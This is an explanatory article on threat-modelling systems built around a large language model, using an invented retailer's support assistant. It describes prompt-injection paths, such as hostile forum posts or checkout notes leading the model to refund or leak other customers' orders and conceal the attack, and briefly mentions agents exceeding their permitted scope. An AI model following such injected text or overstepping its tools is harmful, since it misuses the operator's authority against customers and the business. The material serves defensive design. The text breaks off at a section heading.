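# Treating a large language model as a black box: choosing which interfaces to protect in LLM-based systems

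## What the black box is and what crosses its boundary

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. Companies build LLMs into larger systems, where ordinary software fetches documents for the model, queries databases in response to its output and sends the messages it drafts. Engineers who secure such a system often treat the model as a black box, meaning they describe it only by its inputs and outputs. They focus on protecting the interfaces, which are the channels through which data, instructions or effects cross the boundary of the model or of the system around it.

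Treating the model as a black box is practical because a company that rents a model cannot rebuild it but does control most of what surrounds it. The model is also only one portion of a larger workload, according to AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, and familiar threats such as stolen credentials apply to the rest. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) include the retrieval components, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators in their definition of an LLM system. They point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database.

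In this example, an invented retailer's support assistant answers customer email using a hosted model, which runs on the model supplier's computers. The assistant reads the email, the notes that customers type at checkout and passages from a collection of 5,000 pages, 200 of which are forum posts by customers. It can look up any of 20,000 orders, refund up to $50 per order and send email. Staff see its drafts in a web page.

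### Tokens and context

The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe the usual method for choosing them, byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from the bottom up by repeatedly merging pairs of tokens that often occur together. The output is a probability distribution over that vocabulary:

P(next token | all tokens so far)

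*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a vocabulary cut down to four words to show how a model continues the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all", "the", "your" and "that" the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

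The operator can make the probabilities more uneven or more equal by changing the temperature, a number that divides every score before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1 the probability of "all" rises to 0.95, and at 10 the four words come out nearly even. Always taking the likeliest token would make the output repeatable, but Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners avoid this with large models because the text turns generic and repetitive. Because tokens are instead sampled at random, the same customer email can produce two different drafts on two runs. A deterministic check, by contrast, is a rule that ordinary software enforces, and it gives the same answer for the same request regardless of the model's output.

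A model's context is all the text it receives for one response: the system prompt, user input, retrieved passages, memory and tool results. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, and the application places it before anything the user writes. These parts look like separate messages in the developer's code, but according to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, a chat is a sequence of tokens, in which control tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins.

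In the format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, for example, every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. (The developer message is what most people would call the system prompt.) A message starts with token number 200006, followed by a header that gives the role, and ends with token number 200007. When instructions conflict, the models rank them by role, with system at the top and tool at the bottom. But the network still receives the line between the retailer's rules and a customer's complaint as a few more numbers in the sequence.

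### One email through the support assistant

A customer with three past orders emails a shop to ask for a refund because the kettle in her latest order arrived with a cracked lid. The application starts the context with the system prompt, which sets out the shop's tone and refund policy, and a description of each tool. Then it adds her email. All of this enters through the interface *prompts in*. The system prompt can be much longer than the customer's message. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long.

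Before it calls the model, the application also searches the document store and adds the passages it finds to the context, a step called retrieval. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using systems, describes the usual mechanism. A retriever converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and looks for the stored passages with the nearest embeddings. For the kettle email, it might return the returns policy, a product page and a forum post in which another customer complains about the same lid. Forum posts make up only 4% of the store, but one may well be the closest match for a question like this. The retrieved passages enter through *retrieved data in*.

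The model's first output is a tool call, a message in an agreed format that makes the surrounding software perform an action. It names the order-lookup tool and supplies an order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, the application (or, for some tools, the supplier's servers) runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. The network outputs a tool call the same way it outputs ordinary text, even when the call is a request to move money. In OpenAI's gpt-oss format, a tool call is generated text that ends in its own stop token, number 200012, which the software running the model has to recognise and act on.

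The *tool calls* interface carries data in both directions. The lookup returns the order record with the note that the customer typed at checkout. The application appends both to the context, then sends the whole sequence to the model again, from the system prompt to the latest result. Anthropic describes this as a loop that continues as long as the model outputs another tool call. An agent is a system in which a model chooses tool calls in such a loop, reading each result before choosing the next.

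On the second pass, the model requests a refund of $30. The application uses a deterministic check to compare the amount with the $50 limit, then pays the refund. On the third pass, the model outputs a reply to the customer, which leaves through *responses out* and appears as a draft on the web page that staff use. If the assistant then emails the reply, it uses one more tool call.

These four interfaces exist in the application. At the network's own boundary tokens go in and probabilities for the next token come out, and that is all, apart from side channels such as response times. The difference between a policy page and a forum post, or between a draft and a refund, lies in the software that put the text into the context or that acts on the output. That software is therefore the place where an engineer can treat them differently. By the third pass the context of the kettle email holds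 text from several writers, whom the retailer has very different reasons to trust:

| Text in the context | Who can write it | How it entered |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The retailer's developers | Prompts in |
| The email | Anyone who knows the support address | Prompts in |
| Policy and product pages | The retailer | Retrieved data in |
| Forum posts | Customers | Retrieved data in |
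| Order record | The retailer's order software | Result of a tool call |
| Checkout note | Whoever placed the order | Result of a tool call |
| Earlier tool calls | The model | The application appended them |

### Three meanings of "black box"

Software engineers were hiding the insides of components long before language models. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways to divide a small program that takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and lists all the resulting lines alphabetically. The first followed the flowchart, with separate modules for input, rotation, sorting and output, and a master module to run them in order. All of them depended on how the program stored its lines. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the rest, and other modules reached the stored lines only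 through functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r.

Both programs would work. Parnas then asked what would happen if the designers changed a decision, such as whether to pack four characters into each unit of memory. That change affected every module under the flowchart division, but only the storage module under the other. His principle, which he called information hiding, was that each module's interface should reveal "as little as possible about its inner workings". He faulted his own design by that standard too, because it required the rotation module to deliver the rotated lines in a fixed order. No other module needed that order, and requiring it ruled out some good implementations.

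A hosted model partly fits this pattern. The supplier can replace the network, and the retailer's software goes on sending a context and receiving output in the same format. Hiding also works in the other direction, since according to Anthropic the model receives a tool's description and results but never its code. But while CHAR's specification determines which character comes back, a model's interface fixes the form of the output and very little about its content. The retailer can specify that a refund request will name an order and an amount, but it has no grounds to guarantee that the customer will deserve the money. Users of the abstraction in security can therefore ignore the model's internals, as Parnas's approach allows, but they lack the guarantee that normally comes with that freedom.

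People also call a model a black box because nobody can fully explain how it works. Even developers who can read every number in the network may be unable to say why it produced one answer and not another.

In attack research, "black box" describes a person's level of access to the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list a "black-box prompt user" who can send prompts and observe outputs. This user may know the model's family but doesn't have the hidden prompts or the weights, the learned numbers that define the network. They separately list an adversary who submits many queries and uses the responses to improve each attempt. An outside auditor who can only send queries has the same limited access as these attackers.

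A model can be a black box in one sense but not in another. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, so an attacker is not limited to querying it. Yet its workings remain largely unexplained, and an engineer may still build around it as a sealed module. Jurafsky and Martin treat the network as a black box for teaching, so that their account holds for any architecture. Dehghantanha does so for security, reasoning that operators control the integration layer (the tool formats, the isolation of running code, the retrieval and the policies). From here on, "black box" means only a module that engineers describe by its interface.

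### Threat models, sources, sinks and prompt injection

A threat model is a statement of what to protect, who might attack it, what the attacker can do and what the defender assumes to be true. AWS organises the work around four questions from the security expert Adam Shostack: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? For the support assistant, the things to protect might be the retailer's money and other customers' order records. The attacker might be able to send email, post in the forum and place an order with a note, and the defender might assume that he cannot alter the retailer's own software. Such assumptions deserve as much care as the list of attacks. This example leaves out insiders, compromised outside services and attackers who tamper with components before installation, all of which are among Dehghantanha's five classes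 of adversary.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. Dehghantanha marks two that matter here. Outside content crosses the first when it enters the context, as the customer's email does in the assistant. The model's output crosses the second on its way to anything that executes it, as the refund request does. A boundary can also run through a single component. The retailer's document store holds 4,800 of its own pages and 200 posts from strangers, and one search covers them all.

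OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes two terms from older security practice. A source is a place where an attacker can put text that may reach the model, such as the checkout note. A sink is a place where model output causes an effect that matters, such as the refund tool or the email tool, and an attack needs both a source and a sink. Lecture slides from UT Austin place the trust boundary between them, in the single context where trusted instructions and untrusted data meet. For example, the assistant could retrieve a malicious forum post into its context, look up somebody else's order and email the details to the attacker. This is exfiltration, the movement of private data out of a system to an attacker. It is possible here because the lookup tool can access all 20,000 orders, although the customer in the conversation has only three.

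OpenAI compares the agent in this position to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so other systems cap what the worker can give away. The assistant's $50 limit is the same kind of cap, and it holds no matter how persuasive the email is.

The attack at the start of such a path is usually prompt injection, which is text from an attacker that the model follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and attributes the flaw to how developers build applications. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if the model enforced a firm boundary between the two, which current models do not do. In the post's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's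 system will approve it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An injected refund request may not violate any such policy.

A prompt injection is direct when the attacker addresses the model himself, for example by emailing support with text intended to make the model refund an order that arrived in perfect condition. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the system reads while doing its work, such as a forum post retrieved to answer someone else's question. An injection in an email is direct if the email is the request that a support assistant has to answer, but indirect if the email is outside content that a system reads while sorting an employee's inbox.

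OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection more narrowly, requiring the misleading text to come from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. That would exclude a customer who tries to trick the assistant in his own email. The wider definition suits the retailer better, because such a customer has an obvious motive and needs only the support address. The author of a hostile forum post never has to write to support, and a customer with a genuine complaint may set off the attack.

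## Choosing what to assume about the model

The retailer can work out where an attacker's text might enter the context, but it also has to decide what the model might do after reading that text. For an ordinary module, engineers would look this up in the specification, but no specification determines the content of a model's output, so they have to work from an assumption.

The worst-case assumption is that, once attacker text is in the context, the model may produce any output. To design for it, an engineer lists the effects that the system is permitted to have, then makes sure that the surrounding software confines the system to them:

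for every possible output *o*: effects(*o*) ⊆ permitted effects

This condition depends only on the software that acts on the model's output, which the retailer can read and test, and not on how likely any output is. Dehghantanha and co-author Sajad Homayoun suggest automating the check with a program that explores every state the system can reach. At each step, the program would assume that the model could produce any output, treating it only as an "untrusted proposer" of actions.

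The support assistant meets the condition for one effect, the size of a refund on a single order, because its software checks every refund against the $50 limit. But nothing in the example checks which orders the model selects. In the worst case, the assistant could refund $50 on each of the 20,000 orders, a total of $1 million. If the software accepted only the three orders belonging to the customer in the conversation, she could get at most $150.

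The statistical assumption is that each attempt by an attacker produces a bad output with probability at most *p*. It allows a design in which a bad output would do real damage, as long as bad outputs are rare enough that the retailer can bear the damage. The value of *p* has to come from tests.

### What a small probability adds up to

Suppose that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

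P(at least one success in *n* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5%, the probability of at least one success is about 39% after 100 attempts, passes 50% at the 139th and reaches 99.3% after 1,000. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker may well make that many attempts.

A rate of 0.5% is realistic for a strong model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers controlled part of an email, file or web page that an agent read while working for someone else. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed the attack in its final reply. Claude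 Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of cases, which is higher than their success rates. A retailer that wants to prevent wrongful refunds, whether or not the reply mentions them, would need the higher figure.

The formula is exact, but its assumption of independence is doubtful, partly because some targets are much weaker than others. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives an example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%). If every attempt had carried the same independent risk, we would expect successes in about nine scenarios, but all 15 came from one, where the attack worked 7.5% of the time. An attacker facing a system like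 that one would have an even chance of succeeding within nine attempts.

Other tests show the same clustering:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Predicted if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 27 scenarios broken | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 attempts | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
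| Claude Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |

The coding results are Anthropic's. Schneier (2026) quotes the GPT-5.6 Sol figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In every row, the formula overstates how often an average target is compromised. But the average understates the risk to a company whose own system is one of the weak targets.

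Attackers also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, the attacks on Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time. An attacker's chance of success per attempt may therefore rise from 0.5% to 50% after the first success. Attackers can also practise on other models, in which case the retailer may see only the later attempts. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, although attacks developed on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

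Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. If the retailer blocks a sender after several suspicious emails, the attacker's later attempts may never reach the model.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

The argument for the worst-case assumption starts from how a model reads its input. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. SQL injection is an older attack on databases, and many security engineers use it as their guide to prompt injection.

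SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website might insert a visitor's search text directly into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change what the command does, perhaps making it return every customer's record. A parameterised query prevents this. The application sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The command's structure is already fixed, so the database treats the text only as a value to search for.

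A prompt has no such gap. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to rank messages by role, but this only gives the model a tendency to follow the ranking, which software does not enforce. David C argues that such training, detectors for injected text, and methods of marking which parts of a prompt are data all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

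Schneier makes a stronger claim, that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A commenter on his post objected that the paper Schneier linked to concerns jailbreaks rather than injections, and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. The retailer does not need to settle this dispute, because the worst-case assumption is reasonable as long as no supplier can guarantee that separation in the model the retailer is using now.

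David C concludes that an attacker who can steer the model can do whatever its tools allow, so a designer should picture the attacker using those tools directly. For the support assistant, that means picturing a stranger with access to the order lookup, the refund tool and the company's email. He recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, not just on keeping malicious text away from the model.

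He still thinks it is useful to lower the odds that an injection succeeds. Marking outside text as data can make an injection harder, but he warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. These measures reduce *p*, and the deterministic safeguards limit the damage when an attempt succeeds.

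David C's concern about timing comes from the history of SQL injection. Attacks first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. Safer defaults eventually made the attack rare. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

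### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as an attack on a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing authority the attacker lacks. Hardy (1988) introduced the idea in *The Confused Deputy* with what he called a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file called STAT, in a directory called SYSX, so the company gave it permission to write to files in SYSX. But SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer named BILL as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

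In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which to use for each file. Checking the file's name would not have solved this, because some customers might have had a legitimate reason to write to SYSX, and somebody would have had to update a list of forbidden names whenever a new sensitive file appeared there.

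Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and each customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without access to BILL could not supply a capability for it.

The support assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts on a customer's request but uses the retailer's authority over every order. As in Hardy's story, the danger can arise without any change to the deputy, when the retailer connects a more powerful tool.

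The comparison is weaker when applied to the repair. If Tymshare's compiler had held separate capabilities, its fixed code would always have used the customer's capability for debugging output. But a model that holds capabilities for two customers' orders may still use the wrong one because of something in an email, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Capabilities remain useful because they limit what the model can confuse. For example, if the software gives the assistant access to only three orders, no email can get it access to a fourth.

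### Is the model part of the trusted computing base?

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of parts whose failure breaks a system's security. "Trusted" means only that security depends on a part, whether or not it deserves confidence. A small TCB is better because engineers have less to verify.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the model as a black box and tell operators to assume it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. They call it an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it. Yet they include the model's weights in the trusted computing base (TCB), along with the system prompt, the software that isolates tools, the storage for secrets and the index of private documents.

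These positions seem to conflict. If the software keeps the system safe for every possible output, an attacker who replaced the weights with his own would gain nothing by it, and the weights would not belong in the TCB. If replacing them would break the system's security, some protection must depend on the model behaving well. Imagining the replacement is a useful test of the support assistant:

| What the retailer wants | What it depends on | Would it survive hostile weights? |
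|---|---|---|
| No refund above $50 per order | The refund software | Yes |
| Refunds only for genuine complaints | The model's judgement | No |
| Customers learn only about their own orders | The model's choice of orders, since the lookup tool reaches all 20,000 | No, unless software limits the lookup |
| Replies describe the returns policy correctly | The model, and any staff who check the drafts | Only where staff catch the errors |

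The weights are in the trusted computing base for some of these aims but not for others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a single list for the whole system, so it doesn't show this difference. Whether the system prompt belongs in the trusted computing base also depends on the aim. The refund limit doesn't depend on the prompt, because the software enforces it even if somebody deletes the whole prompt. A rule that exists only in the prompt depends on both the prompt and the weights.

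It is also worth listing the weights separately from prompt injection, because injection needs attacker text in the context, while a model with tampered weights could misbehave even when the retailer has written every word. Skipping the software's checks whenever the context contained no outside text would therefore leave the retailer safe from injection but still exposed to tampering. A model can also misbehave without any outside attacker, as several disclosures in 2026 of agents exceeding their permitted scope show. It is therefore safer to apply the worst-case assumption to every context.

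Output checks cannot protect all the data sent to a hosted model. The supplier holds the weights and receives the order records that the retailer places in the context, so a compromised supplier could leak those records without the model producing any suspicious output. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge the compromise of commercial model providers as a wider risk but leave it out of scope. The retailer can do the same, but should state in the threat model that it assumes the supplier is not compromised.

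### What the worst case rules out

Critics can fairly object that the worst-case assumption rules out useful products. David C mentions a proposal to drop a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. According to The Record, the proposal's author admitted that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A support assistant's purpose is to act on emails from strangers, for example, so a strict limit could make it pointless.

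Which designs the assumption rules out depends on which refunds the retailer permits. If the retailer permits refunds only for genuine complaints, no automatic design can pass, because software cannot inspect the kettle's lid. But shops have always refunded some dishonest customers and treated the loss as a cost of business. The retailer could permit any refund of up to $50 on the sender's own orders and ask staff to approve anything else. The assistant would still settle most small complaints without staff, and the retailer could state its maximum loss in advance.

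Some products have no comparable compromise. Suppose an assistant reads email from anyone, has access to all of a company's files and can send them to any address. In the worst case, every file leaks, and a limit strict enough to prevent that might leave nothing worth selling. David C answers that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Some companies will lose a product they wanted, and the objection is right that this is a drawback.

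### Models that resist most injections

A better objection is that many recent models resist most of the injections that testers try. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. When Opus 5 used a web browser with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

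Outsiders have had similar experiences. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and every attempt failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines in its prompt telling it not to reveal secrets or run commands in response to an email.

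However, the browser result depends heavily on the safeguards. One inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and another blocks dangerous tool calls. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios and in 3.70% of attempts, even with only ten attempts per scenario. The absence of successful attacks with the safeguards on is therefore at least partly evidence for protecting the interfaces. The result is still statistical, because these safeguards are detectors that can fail.

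Failure rates also vary greatly between settings. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 did almost as well as Opus 5, with attack success rates of 2.6% and 2.0% after 15 attempts. But in the browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. A company that switched from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 might have expected an improvement based on the benchmark, but found that attacks in a browser succeeded more often. The black-box view makes it easy to replace one model with another, but the old model's value of *p* does not apply to the new one.

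The route of the attack also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. TechRepublic cautions that these rates come from test environments and are not the probability of a breach in a working product. A retailer that used the direct-attack rate to estimate the risk from its customer emails would learn little about the risk from its forum posts.

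Many customers cannot obtain a suitable figure. VentureBeat compared safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 series and Meta's Llama models, and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rises with repeated attempts. Published rates can also be too high or too low. Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because their contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. They also warn that even a low rate is a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside messages a day.

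All 6,000 attempts in Irarrázaval's challenge failed, but even if they were independent, that result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a *p* of about 0.05%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. A more skilled attacker might do better. Willison was surprised by the result and credits the developers' training, but he still would not deploy a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

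The measured rate is more useful for estimating losses that the retailer has already agreed to bear. Suppose fraudsters place 1,000 orders and send one email about each, and the software limits each refund to $50 and to the sender's own order. If the attempts are independent and *p* is 0.5%, the retailer can expect to lose about $250. If the fraudsters reuse their first successful email and it works half the time from then on, the expected loss rises to about $20,000. The most they can take is $50,000, whichever model the retailer uses.

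## Listing the interfaces and deciding which to protect first

Besides the $50 refund limit, the retailer could put checks at many other points, from the inbox to the web page that staff use, but it cannot build them all at once. Engineers can choose between them in five steps:

1. Draw the data flows.
2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. List the sources and sinks.
4. Trace every path from a source to a sink.
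5. Place checks so that every path meets at least one.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram shows how information moves through a system. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) lists the diagram's four elements. A process is any running code, such as the program that assembles the assistant's context. A data store, such as the order database, holds data. An external entity is a person, or code outside the designer's control. Data flows are the arrows that connect the other three.

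The original notation had no symbol for trust. Security engineers later added the trust boundary, a line that crosses some of the arrows. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) distinguishes the boundary from the interface where data crosses it. The boundary is the change in security assumptions between sender and receiver, and the interface might be an API call or a message.

The order lookup needs a boundary even though both ends of the call are the retailer's own software, because the order record includes a note that a customer typed at checkout. The retailer can rely on the order number and price in that record but has no reason to rely on the note, so the boundary lies within the record, between those fields and the note. An engineer who looked for boundaries only at the edge of the company's network would miss it.

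### STRIDE

Once they have a diagram, many engineers look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat:

| Threat | Meaning | Example in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger forges a customer's address on an email |
| Tampering | Altering data or behaviour without permission | The model follows an instruction in a forum post |
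| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies asking for a refund, and no log shows which email led to it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong person | A reply contains another customer's order |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unavailable | A flood of long emails delays genuine complaints |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Somebody who can only send email gets the use of the refund tool |

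According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), analysts go through the elements of the diagram and identify which threats apply to each. They then assess impact and likelihood, plan countermeasures and record the remaining risk wherever they accept a threat. Checking every element for all six STRIDE threats takes a long time, so a variant called STRIDE-per-element covers only the threats relevant to each type of element. Analysts check processes for all six threats, external entities for spoofing and repudiation, and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

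### How a healthcare assistant looks under STRIDE

In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) applied STRIDE-per-element to a design adapted from openCHA, an open-source assistant that answers health questions. Their version has two main programs around the LLM. The Task Executor fetches patient records and calls outside services for translation, medical knowledge and data analysis, while the Task Planner exchanges prompts with the LLM until it has a satisfactory answer. Their diagram has five external entities, 33 data flows, seven processes and four data stores, divided by eight trust boundaries. One boundary surrounds the platform that holds patient records, and another marks everything that enters or leaves the LLM as untrusted.

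They drew the LLM as a process rather than a data store, because the checklist for a data store omits spoofing and elevation of privilege. They also planned to run the model on their own computers. If they had rented it through an API, they write, they would have drawn it as an external entity and looked mainly for spoofing and repudiation.

The retailer rents its model, so this choice affects it directly. Nagaraja and Bahsi list prompt injection as tampering at two elements, the LLM process and the flow from the user to the web application. But in the four elements they work through in print, indirect injection appears only at the LLM process. If the retailer draws its model as an external entity and follows the checklist mechanically, it never asks about tampering there and would have to find the hostile forum post by examining the flow out of the document store. A simple remedy is to draw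 the program that assembles the context as a separate process, which gets all six questions wherever the model runs.

Listing an attack at two elements can be useful, because each can be defended in a different way. Nagaraja and Bahsi propose a filter on the flow from the user and further training for the model, and they note that separate teams usually own these. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent software, similarly splits tampering in two, because attacker-controlled data crosses one boundary at the program that builds the prompt and another at the program that carries out tool calls. In the retailer's case, a single "prompt injection" entry would hide the fact that a hostile refund request can still fail after its text has reached the model.

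A weakness of the healthcare study is that it generally excludes components inside a boundary from direct analysis. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a follow-up on the same assistant, also assumes that flows within a boundary are secure. But the Task Executor, the Task Planner and a store of intermediate data share one boundary, and the store holds both user prompts and material from outside services. Text from a poisoned medical source could cross the boundary once and then pass unchecked between these components.

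A list of single elements also shows little about how an attack moves from one to the next. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes a study of a test system for power-grid measurement. The study found STRIDE effective for individual components but noted that the method can miss threats that arise only when components interact. The healthcare follow-ups address this by building attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) adds defences to the branches and uses the resulting trees to quantify risk.

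### The boundary inside the context

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of models delivered as cloud services and drew a general map of such a service. It has five layers:

- **Model supply:** the training data, the weights and any versions customised for particular customers.
- **Inference runtime:** the software that runs many customers' requests on shared hardware.
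- **Interface:** the API, which identifies callers, limits their use and bills them.
- **Context assembly:** the developer's software that builds the context.
- **Output:** the replies that users see and the actions that tools carry out.

The supplier usually runs model supply, the runtime and the interface, and the retailer runs context assembly. Five trust boundaries separate the parties:

| Boundary | What it separates | In the support assistant |
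|---|---|---|
| TB1 | Client and interface | The retailer's software and the supplier's API |
| TB2 | Customers who share a runtime | The retailer and other companies on the same machines |
| TB3 | Text of different privilege within one context | The retailer's rules, the customer's email, and outside text such as forum posts |
| TB4 | Customer and provider | The retailer and the company that receives its data and bills it |
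| TB5 | Provider and its own suppliers | The model company and its sources of data and software |

The retailer can do little about TB2 or TB5, which are inside the supplier's business. TB3 is in the retailer's own layer, but Zhou and colleagues find that it "has no enforcement point in current models". At TB1, the API can reject a caller without a valid key, but no equivalent mechanism inside the model can stop a forum post from influencing a refund.

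Software outside the model can enforce TB3 instead. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe RobustRAG, which obtains a separate answer from each retrieved passage and combines the answers so that a limited number of corrupted passages cannot change the result. Such designs cannot handle tasks whose steps must depend on untrusted data. That is a serious limitation for the support assistant, which reads a stranger's email to decide whether to look up an order or pay a refund.

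### Tracing an attack through a threat graph

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a causal threat graph to trace an attack from one end of a system to the other. Each node is a stage of the system or a state it can be in, and each edge means one node can influence the next. Engineers label an edge with the technique an attacker would use and the conditions that technique requires, and they mark the edges that a defence would block.

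One path through the support assistant looks like this:

forum post → document store → context → model → refund request → payment

The edge from the store to the context works only if retrieval selects the post, and the edge from the request to the payment works only if the amount is $50 or less. If the refund software also limited payments to the current customer's orders, the engineer could mark the edge from the request to the payment as blocked for other customers' orders.

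An agent loops but the graph does not, so an engineer has to draw each pass separately. For example, a checkout note enters the context only after the model has requested an order. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a related case in which an attacker uses one tool to set up the use of another, and each step looks harmless by itself.

They also define a measure called privilege-escalation distance (PED). If *U* is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, then

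PED = the smallest number of edges on any path from a member of *U* to a member of Π

The forum post above is five edges from a payment. An email goes straight into the context and is four edges away, so the assistant's PED is at most four. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat a higher value as a sign of more barriers, but an edge is not always a barrier. The document store adds an edge without inspecting anything, and a strict refund check might add no edges. The measure is better for noticing a very short path than for comparing defences, unless engineers weight each edge by how hard it is to get past.

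### Nine paths through the support assistant

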